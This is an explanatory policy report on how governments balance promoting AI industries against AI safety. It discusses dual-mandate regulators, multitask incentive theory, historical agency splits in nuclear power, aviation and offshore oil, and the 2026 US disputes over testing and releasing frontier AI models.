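# AI promotion versus AI safety inside one government: how the conflicts arise and what has settled them

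## What are the two goals, and when do they actually conflict?

Most governments want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to grow, invest and win customers abroad, and they also want to keep AI systems from doing harm. Different departments usually handle the two goals, though some governments give both to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, calls the balance between competitiveness and safety a central tension of the American debate.

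Promotion means making a national AI industry larger and more competitive. Governments do this through subsidies, research money, permits (for example, quick planning approval for a data centre), and export support, such as trade missions and pressure on foreign governments to open their markets. They also help companies get compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading AI policies, adds staff training, rules flexible enough to fit new products, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

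AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether caused by accidents, criminals or a loss of human control. Governments can test models, above all before general release (pre-deployment testing), and they usually test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can also impose mandates (legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents), order recalls of products already on sale, and write liability rules that settle who pays for damage. Pre-deployment testing can delay a release, while recalls and liability apply only afterwards, so companies tend to fight over them in different ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington's attention is moving from safety, in the sense of giving AI systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. This section treats both as part of the safety goal because both aim to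 prevent harm.

A promotion ministry is a department whose main task is growth, investment or competitiveness in AI. A safety agency is a public body that tests AI systems or works to prevent harm from them, with or without legal powers. A body has a dual mandate if it must, in law or in practice, both promote an industry and regulate it. Real governments don't always separate these roles. The US Department of Commerce is mostly a promotion ministry, but it houses the main federal unit for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That unit began as the AI Safety Institute and was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the summer of 2026.

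Much of the work of promoting AI does not conflict with making it safe. Funding doctoral students does not weaken safety tests, and protecting a data centre against theft benefits both investors and the public. The goals conflict only when a decision affects both and every remaining option that is better for one is worse for the other. People who disagree about whether promotion and safety conflict therefore often disagree about how many options remain that serve both.

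### Five kinds of conflict

Where the goals do collide, the dispute is about one of five things:

- What a rule says: Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites China's rules on generative AI of July 2023, from which regulators dropped the blanket licensing that their own draft had contained.
- When a rule applies: the European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, places on high-risk systems.
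- Who gets the money: CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- Who has the authority: some US officials objected in June 2026 that a new presidential order gave another group work that CAISSI was already doing, as the Wall Street Journal reported and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised.
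- What may be published: in the same month administration officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models.

Some kinds of conflict are easier to compromise on than others. Dates and budgets are easy to split. For example, a ministry that wants a two-year grace period and an agency that wants none can settle on one year. The wording of a rule is a little harder to split. Authority can hardly be split at all, because the stricter body decides if either can block a model, and the laxer body decides if either can approve it alone. Publication is difficult for a different reason. A government can't take back a report once it is out, so it will usually withhold the report while it is undecided.

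A single dispute can be of two kinds at once. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who told CAISSI to stop publishing, and Gizmodo, again citing the Journal, counted him among the winners from the new order. The dispute was ostensibly about publication but at least as much about authority.

### Does safety cost a country its lead?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that two stories with directly conflicting implications have driven AI policy. One is that AI may escape human control, so the world should slow down together, and the other is that nations are racing, so each should speed up alone. The group adds that many of the leading players want to believe both. Others deny, for various reasons, that there is a choice to make.

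The Trump administration and much of the American industry hold that regulation would lose the United States its lead over China. Senator Ted Cruz described the choice as one between outracing China in innovation and saddling developers with "European-style regulations". The best argument for this view is that the lead is short. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months, as reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On that estimate, a compulsory 90-day review of every new model would use up between a third and a half of the lead. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 reportedly set the review window at 90 days, though the order Trump signed in June 2026 asks for up to 30 days from companies that volunteer. Trump granted that AI needs some regulation but argued that winning would itself help to deal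 with the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he again warned that robust rules would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

The arithmetic rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that a review delays a company by its full length, although the company can run its own checks and keep training its next model during those weeks. The second is that rivals face no rules. China has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023. Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment, though most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. China's government also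 doesn't talk about rules as a handicap to avoid. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's stance.

A second camp, strong in Brussels, holds that trust and safety speed adoption. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office, has said, "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation." *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that quotes Sioli, cites medical devices and chemicals as industries that embraced strong safety rules and kept public confidence.

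The best support for the trust argument is data from older industries, much of which Abiri collects. Firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox for new products reached the market 40% faster than through the standard procedure, and a separate study found that they raised 15% more funding. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. There is some support from AI too, where a company planning a product can be better off with a rule it dislikes than with one it cannot predict. In June 2026 the White House proposed vetting AI models after long leaving the industry alone, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

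But those numbers show only that a well-run rule beats a badly run one. The sandbox was faster than the same regulator's ordinary procedure, and recent drug reviews are faster than those of the 1980s. Neither comparison is between having a rule and having none, which is the choice a promotion ministry believes it faces. Abiri concedes that bad rules do real damage: the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

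Trust sells a product when the risk falls on the buyer. But if a model helps a stranger break into a hospital's network, the victim never bought the model, and its customers may have been happy with it. Promotion and safety are most likely to conflict over harms like this, because the market pays little to prevent them.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes a third position in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepting that there is a race but questioning whether deregulation wins it. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight now to win the race and dealing with the consequences afterwards. This policy makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow developers enough that removing them speeds up development substantially, and being first must add more to national security than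 lightly supervised models take away.

Abiri's evidence is strongest on whether a country can keep a lasting lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity over this period and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the catch-up to falling costs, the open release of many models, and researchers who take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Later figures mostly confirm the catch-up. The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, based on Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Business Today (2026), citing the same index, reported that the gap had "effectively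 closed" and that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025.

The March figure comes from Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464, and a 39-point difference means that users prefer the leading model in roughly 56 comparisons out of 100. Arena scores measure which answers people like. They are weak evidence of which model is better at finding flaws in software or helping to design a pathogen, the abilities that matter for security, so Sacks's six to nine months and Stanford's 2.7% could both be right.

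This is the weakest point of Abiri's argument. A related weakness is that if the leaders are almost level, even a small delay could change who is in front, so the narrow gap supports Sacks's case for hurrying as well as Abiri's case against it. The dispute therefore depends on what a government can do with a lead of a few months, and Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year in front brought decisive benefits. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave one practical answer when it at first held back the general release of its Mythos model and let a limited group of organisations use it to look for security holes. The short lead was useful in that case, but only because the company used it to be cautious.

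### Those who can test and those who can decide

A government that has settled its position and wants to act on a particular model needs someone who can find out what the model is able to do and someone with the power to act on the finding. These are seldom the same people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the AI safety talks between the United States and China, calls this the expertise-authority gap.

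Within the US government, CAISSI has the most expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. The National Security Agency and the other security bodies have far more influence in Washington, but their staff know more about networks and adversaries than about interpreting a model's test results. The Department of Energy is a partial exception. Its nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

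China has a similar split between authority and expertise. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, clears generative AI services before the public can use them, but its strengths are in information control and data security. The skill in assessing frontier risks is in places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no power to issue orders. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does no testing of its own.

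The Asia Society analysts trace the gap to the way governments are organised. Ministries are divided by subject, but a frontier model affects cyber defence, biology, trade and the army at the same time. A second cause seems likely but is harder to show. Testers build their expertise by working regularly with the laboratories, and laboratories may give more access to a body that cannot punish them. If so, giving CAISSI a veto could reduce the access that makes it expert.

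In the United States, one agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and writes the safety standards. A tester that can't write standards has little left except publication, so pausing CAISSI's reports weakened it more than the word "pause" suggests. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, ABC News reported. The White House also completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

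One way to narrow the gap is to have the experts work more closely with decision-makers. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers expect this to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry, which could happen even if the centre gains prominence and money.

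### How governments settle a dispute, and how to tell whether they have

A coordination mechanism is a standing procedure or body that decides between departments with conflicting aims. Governments have relied on seven, some of which decide a dispute while others only shape it:

- Tie-breaker at the centre: a president, prime minister or cabinet office has the last word when departments cannot agree.
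- Separation of bodies: the government splits a dual mandate and gives promotion and regulation to different organisations.
- Concurrence right: one body cannot act until another has agreed.
- One combined law: the legislature puts support for the industry and duties on it into a single act.
- Delay: the government moves the date on which a rule begins to bind, through a grace period or a review.
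- Conditions on funding: the government pays for compute or research only if the recipient accepts safety requirements.
- Published advice: a safety agency without a veto makes its findings public, and the department that decides must answer for ignoring them.

Governments like to announce that they have struck a balance, so the word "resolved" needs a stricter meaning. A conflict counts as resolved if it passes four steps:

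1. There was a real dispute. Two bodies, or two parts of one body, wanted incompatible things on a specific question.
2. Somebody decided the substance. A new deadline or a request for further study does not count.
3. The decision held. No fixed period suits every case, but a decision that has outlived a change of minister or an attempt to overturn it is better evidence than one a few months old.
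4. Both goals kept protection that an outsider can measure. On one side that might be models released or money invested, and on the other tests completed or duties in force.

In a hypothetical case, a safety agency wants 60 days to test every frontier model before release, and the promotion ministry wants no test at all. The cabinet gives the agency 20 working days, after which the company may release the model even if the test is unfinished. The conflict is resolved because, two years and one election later, the rule still stands, companies are releasing models on time, and they have fixed faults that the agency found.

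The same dispute could have ended in three other ways. First, one goal could win outright, either because the cabinet scraps the test or because it grants the 60 days and companies take their releases elsewhere. A voluntary test that hardly any company takes also belongs in this group. Second, the cabinet could postpone the dispute by ordering a review or setting a grace period without settling the substance. Third, the dispute could move to another body, such as a court, the legislature or the president's own staff. This can look like a settlement because the two departments stop arguing and the file closes, but the dispute starts again from the first step in the new body. The move can still help if that body has a power to decide that the old ones lacked.

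## What happens when one body both promotes and polices an industry?

When something goes wrong in an industry that one government body both promotes and regulates, politicians tend to blame the double role and split the body. The United States did this with nuclear power in 1974 and offshore oil in 2010, and Japan did it with nuclear power in 2012. Proposals to move the American centre for testing AI models out of the Commerce Department rest on the same reasoning. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect a dual mandate to damage safety work, but the record of the bodies that governments have split is more mixed.

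### Why effort drifts towards the task that shows

The theory comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does the work and has to divide time between several tasks. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity badly, so a teacher paid this way will drill the basic skills and neglect the rest. Even a hardworking, honest teacher would do this, because an hour on arithmetic earns more than an hour on essays.

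Officials in a body that both promotes and polices an industry answer to a minister or legislature. Their promotion work produces results that are easy to count, such as licences issued or money invested. Good safety work produces much less to count, because it prevents accidents that might not have happened anyway. A minister who bases praise, budgets and better jobs on visible results will therefore reward promotion more, perhaps without meaning to.

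The mathematics is short. In a simplified version of the model, an official chooses how much effort to put into promotion (p) and into safety (s) so as to make this sum as large as possible:

a·p + b·s − C(p + s)

Here a is the reward for each unit of promotion work, b is the reward for each unit of safety work, and C is the burden of the effort on the official, which depends only on the total. An extra hour is equally burdensome on either task, so the official will do some of both only if a and b are equal. If a is even slightly larger, the official will put all the effort into promotion.

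If nobody can measure safety work at all, b is zero, and the only way to get any safety work out of this official is to set a to zero too and pay a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for a building contractor whose courtesy and care the customer cannot measure. When the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract has no performance pay, even if the other part is easy to measure. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for most civil servants.

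In an invented example, a body has ten units of effort to divide between promoting an industry and keeping it safe. Its officials earn three points of career credit for each unit of promotion work but only one for each unit of safety work, because two-thirds of their safety work never shows. Ten units of promotion earn them 30 points, an even split earns 20, and ten units of safety earn 10, so officials who care only about credit will spend everything on promotion. The public needs both jobs done, so the example measures public benefit as promotion effort multiplied by safety effort. The officials' choice produces 10 × 0 = 0, while an even split would have produced 5 × 5 = 25.

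The government could fix this within the one body by cutting the credit for promotion to one point. The officials then have no reason to favour either task and will divide their time as instructed. But people work less hard for weak rewards. If the officials work at 80% of their capacity, they spend four units on each task and the public gets 16.

With two bodies of five units each, the government can keep the three-point reward for promotion. The promotion ministry spends all five of its units. The safety agency, still on one point, spends only four, but it has no other task to spend them on, and the public gets 20. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that an employer who divides many tasks between two identical workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first.

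Their proof leaves out any help that one task gives to another, as they acknowledge. In real governments, the people who license a reactor and the people who inspect it need each other's information. If each of the two bodies in the example must use one unit to keep the other informed, the public benefit falls to 4 × 3 = 12, which is less than a single body produces with weak rewards. Two bodies do better only if each uses less than about half a unit on coordination.

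| Arrangement | Promotion effort | Safety effort | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, 3 points for promotion and 1 for safety | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One body, 1 point for each | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Two bodies, no coordination needed | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Two bodies, one unit each on coordination | 4 | 3 | 12 |

A government that prefers to keep one body can also restrict its officials' outside activities. The model implies that these restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. A safety official may be tempted to cultivate a future employer in the industry, and a ban on taking such jobs partly achieves what a bonus for good inspections cannot.

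### Neglect without corruption

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the multitask model to American federal agencies and argues that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and that interferes with one that is easier to measure. It argues that this can happen even without capture, a common explanation for weak regulators, in which an industry turns the regulator to its own purposes. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which the law requires to manage national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife. Some observers accuse it of having put timber, the easiest of the five to count, first for decades.

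Agencies seldom correct their own neglect of a secondary goal. They have habits, and a clear mission helps them attract and keep good staff, so giving that goal equal weight is painful. The remedy therefore usually has to come from outside, and Biber sorts the options by how intrusive they are. A legislature can take the decision back, split the agency, or order it to find better ways of measuring the neglected goal. It can also have another agency monitor the first. The monitor may only be able to comment, which Biber, borrowing from two other law professors, calls the "agency as lobbyist", or it may be able to block decisions, which he calls the "agency as regulator". These correspond to the published advice and concurrence right described in the previous section.

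Giving another agency the power to block a decision gets more attention for the neglected goal, but it has larger drawbacks. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure that their actions do not wipe out a species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the outcome. This gives the wildlife experts real influence but also leads to a great deal of litigation. Biber has reservations about splitting goals between agencies because it is often not feasible when the goals are entangled. For example, the National Park Service has to let visitors drive into the Yosemite Valley and also keep the valley's air clean, and it would be hard to make one agency responsible for the cars and another for the air.

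Dividing the work can also leave a government better informed. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for relying on opposed parties, as courts do, rather than on one neutral investigator. A decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator has searched, and often can base the investigator's reward only on the decision that follows.

Suppose a government approves a product if it sees only favourable evidence, bans it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and otherwise leaves things as they are. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds half the time. A neutral investigator who is rewarded whenever the government acts has good reason to search once. But after finding favourable evidence, the investigator has no reason to look for unfavourable evidence, because there is a 50% chance of finding it and losing the reward. Rewarding the investigator when nothing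 changes does not help either, because the investigator could earn that reward without searching. Two advocates avoid this problem. One gains from approval and looks for favourable evidence, the other gains from a ban and looks for unfavourable evidence, and each has reason to expose what the other hides.

A promotion ministry and a separate safety agency can work as advocates of this kind on two conditions, which governments don't always meet. A tie-breaker above them has to listen to both and decide, and the two need comparable resources. A ministry that can call on the engineers and lawyers of a whole industry will out-argue an agency that depends on that industry's companies for access to their products.

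### Four separations

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both sponsored and regulated civilian nuclear power from 1954. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation on regulators with several jobs, describes years of mounting complaints in the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's rules could not prevent a meltdown or contain its effects. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own researchers disputed its assurances about emergency cooling. Congress responded to this criticism, rather than to any single accident, with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The act gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to another new body, which the Department of Energy absorbed in 1977.

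The first serious test of the split came in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and concluded that the NRC as it stood could not provide an acceptable level of safety, and that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced it. That is not surprising, since the AEC's regulatory staff had moved to the NRC and kept their habits. The NRC then tightened its rules on operator training and stationed its own inspectors permanently at every plant. No American commercial reactor has melted since, and the split between promotion and regulation has lasted for half a century.

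Congress treated the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) much more mildly. From its founding in 1958, the agency had a legal duty both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. On 11 May 1996, a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire had started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed wrongly, and it emerged that FAA staff had already urged a new review of the airline's right to fly. Within weeks the transport secretary asked Congress to make safety the agency's single primary mission, and in October Congress passed a law with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate".

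Congress removed the word "promotion" but kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. It moved no staff or functions to another body. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to deal with a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. Thirteen years later, Biber still listed the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals.

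The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that he would split it up, which required only a departmental order. A revenue office opened in October 2010, and a leasing bureau and a safety bureau followed in October 2011, all within the same department.

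The new safety bureau wrote stricter rules for controlling wells in 2016. It relaxed them in 2019 under President Trump and tightened them again in 2023 under President Biden. Although the bureau was dedicated to safety, it belonged to a department whose secretary answered to the president, and its rules followed the president's wishes.

In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency sat inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an inquiry set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. According to Carrigan, the government first planned to merge the agency with an advisory commission inside the Environment Ministry, but opposition parties wanted a regulator more independent of ministers. In June 2012 the Diet passed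 a law creating an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry only for administrative purposes. It opened that September. After a transitional period, the law also barred officials who had joined the authority from the promoting ministries from returning to them, the sort of ban that the multitask model supports.

Japan's authority has used its independence to write new safety standards and make every operator apply again to run its reactors. In November 2024 it refused an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. But a law passed in 2023 moved the decision on how long reactors may run to the industry ministry, which is in charge of promotion. Until then, the law that the authority enforces had limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one extension of 20. The new law lets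 plants run for longer by not counting years spent shut down. The authority agreed to the change by four votes to one, and it still checks whether ageing reactors are safe.

Of the four cases, only the American and Japanese nuclear splits put promotion and regulation under separate authorities. The other two changed only the wording or the office responsible within one department, so the same politician still controls the rewards, which limits what can be learned from them.

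### What 144 agencies show

Famous disasters are a poor sample because dual-mandate bodies that do their job get little attention. Carrigan tested the conventional view on a broader set of agencies, using ratings from the George W. Bush administration. Between 2002 and 2008, examiners at the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme, with the agencies taking part. Carrigan used the part of each rating that scored, from 0 to 100, whether the programme had achieved its goals. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes into funding-weighted averages for 144 agencies. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

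| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points below all the others taken together, a gap that would appear by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real difference. The gap hardly changed when Carrigan controlled for the agencies' budgets, political leanings and parent departments. Agencies that combined other kinds of programme, such as grants and research, mostly showed no significant penalty, so combining jobs does not fully explain the gap. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, later found that agencies with more programmes perform worse.

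In mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and non-regulatory programmes scored 48.2, so both did about equally badly. This doesn't fit the theory of drifting effort, which predicts lower scores for the regulatory programmes because officials neglect them for their other work. Confusion explains at least part of the result better than neglect does. In staff surveys, 29% of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But confusion accounted for only some of the performance gap, and Carrigan suspects that the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating tasks that depend on each other.

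The data have limits. Examiners working for a Republican president gave agencies with conservative leanings noticeably higher marks, and although Carrigan corrected for this bias, it was as large as the effect he was looking for. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. More important, "something else" covers far more than promoting the regulated industry. An agency that issues safety rules and also pays out research grants counts as mixed, so the study does not isolate the combination that worries people about AI. It also can't show what would have happened if the 38 mixed agencies had been split. Congress may give difficult, entangled jobs to a single agency because they can't be done separately, in which case two agencies might score even lower.

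Carrigan argues that something like this was true of MMS. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore oil leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. This led to backlogs and quarrels over jurisdiction. Oil companies took oil without reporting it, and a commission of inquiry estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. James Watt, then interior secretary, combined these jobs in MMS to improve coordination, with the approval of the congressional committee that funded it. In 2010, critics said this combination created a conflict of interest.

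Watt's officials also separated the royalty collectors from the inspectors. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. Carrigan concludes that royalty collection did little to weaken safety, and that the separation mostly hurt royalty collection. For instance, when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections to the people who checked the royalties.

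However, the same division handled both leasing and inspection, in close contact. Carrigan accepts that a conflict existed but attributes its outcome to politics. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents wanted more drilling. They increased funding for leasing and resource surveys, and a 2006 law opened millions of acres of the Gulf that had been off limits. Opinion polls also showed growing support for drilling. Shortly before the explosion, Barack Obama remarked that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Carrigan argues that a single-purpose regulator would have faced the same demands, and that its critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted them.

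This argument is more persuasive about the royalties than about the leases. Politicians did want more drilling, but a combined agency made it easier to get. Some MMS scientists believed that managers had dismissed their warnings about environmental risk when deciding what to lease. A separate safety agency might have turned those warnings into an official objection, which a minister would have had to overrule in public. Even if the leasing had gone ahead, outsiders could then have seen that there was a dispute.

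Some of the scandals had nothing to do with how the agency was organised. The inspectors in one Louisiana office who accepted hunting trips and meals from drilling companies had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and many had worked on the same platforms. Renaming the agency did not change their backgrounds. In *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (Policy Perspectives, 2018), Carrigan urged governments to resist the impulse to reorganise an agency after a disaster. His book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) describes harmful cycles in which politicians combine functions to improve coordination, split them after a failure, and later combine them again.

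### The 737 MAX

Aviation shows that a change of mandate can do little on its own. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient jet that Airbus had begun to sell, and promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The final version relied on a single sensor. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

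By then the FAA had been free of its promotional duty for more than 20 years. Yet the House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, found that the agency had deferred to Boeing. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to employees on Boeing's payroll, some of whom knew of problems that the FAA never heard about. On other safety questions, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a repair.

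The multitask model explains this better than the wording of the statute does. Congress had stopped asking the FAA to promote aviation, but the agency's incentives had not changed. Congress still asked for quick certification, and laws passed in 2012 and 2018 pressed the agency to delegate more. A manufacturer and its senators complain immediately when a certificate is late, but a software flaw draws no complaints before a plane crashes.

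The 737 MAX crashes are good evidence against relying on an edited mission statement but weak evidence against creating two bodies, because Congress moved nothing out of the FAA in 1996. Three Mile Island is stronger evidence against separation, since it happened four years after nuclear regulation was split from promotion, though four years is not long for a new agency to develop its own habits. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept the FAA whole, but in December 2020 it required the agency to approve the individual company employees who certify planes on its behalf and gave it more money for technical staff.

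### What separation costs

Expertise suffers first when promotion and policing are separated, because the people who promote a technology usually know most about it. They pay for its research and talk to its engineers every week. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, after the 2008 financial crisis, the bank's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that supervising banks gave it knowledge it needed for its other work. Critics replied that the Fed's own officials had been stationed inside Lehman Brothers and had failed to stop it hiding its debts. As Carrigan recounts, Congress left supervision with the Fed but raised its rank by creating a vice chair for supervision, appointed by the president. It moved consumer protection into a new bureau with its own director.

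A regulator that loses its experts has to rely on outside ones, and the easiest to find are in the industry it regulates. The FAA came to rely more on Boeing's engineers partly because it could not match the company's knowledge. Japan's nuclear authority, by contrast, absorbed a separate organisation of technical specialists in 2014 so that its own staff could check operators' calculations.

Separating the two roles also slows decisions, for the reason in the last line of the worked example. Breaking up MMS took almost a year and a half, and the department acknowledged in its plan that the leasing and safety bureaus would still need "close program coordination". The operator of Japan's Tomari 3 reactor applied for approval under the new standards in July 2013, and the authority granted it in July 2025. The authority isn't responsible for every such delay. In the Tsuruga case, it suspended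 its review after the operator rewrote geological data in its application. But nobody at a body that only regulates has the job of assessing the harm caused by delay.

Promotion ministries worry most that a separate safety regulator will be over-cautious. If a regulator approves a product that kills people, everyone knows whom to blame, but the people who would have gained from a rejected product seldom know that they lost anything. An official whose only task is safety therefore has much more reason to refuse a product than to approve it. Likewise, if a safety agency delays an AI model for six months, there will be no identifiable victims, even if hospitals or small firms would have made good use of the model.

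Critics of the NRC say that this is what happened to American nuclear power. President Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the commission contrasted the 133 completed reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with only two authorised since then that had entered commercial operation. The comparison makes the AEC look better than it should, because the NRC itself issued some of the permits before 1978, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. Still, Congress shared some of the complaint, and American politicians have restored a little of the promotional role that was removed from the regulator fifty years earlier. In 2024 Congress, with votes from both parties, told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy,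 and Trump's order added an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors.

Caution can cause deaths as well as raise costs. After Fukushima, Japan shut all its reactors and burned imported fuel, which raised electricity prices, and households used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident. Local opposition and national politics closed most of the plants before the new authority existed, so these deaths can't be blamed on separating promotion from safety regulation. They do show how large an unmeasured harm can grow while attention is on another one.

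A government can also keep the body whole and measure the goal it neglects, a remedy Biber calls innovation. The US Food and Drug Administration has to keep dangerous drugs off the market and get useful ones to patients quickly. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review deadlines, and reviews became much faster. But once speed was measured, reviewers began rushing to approve drugs just before the deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings later or to leave the market.

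## Who decides whether a powerful AI model may be released in the United States?

No American agency approves AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. A company may release a frontier model when it likes, because no federal law requires it to test the model first or share the results. Yet in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models offline and held up one of OpenAI's. People close to the president settled those cases, and the government's own testers had little influence.

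### The camps

Four groups in the administration have competed to decide whether powerful AI models may be released. People involved called the dispute a "knife fight", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, which describes the situation in May 2026.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, wants civilians to test models under voluntary agreements. The testers work at the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency best known for measurement standards. Another part of the department controls exports, a power that turned out to matter more than the testing.

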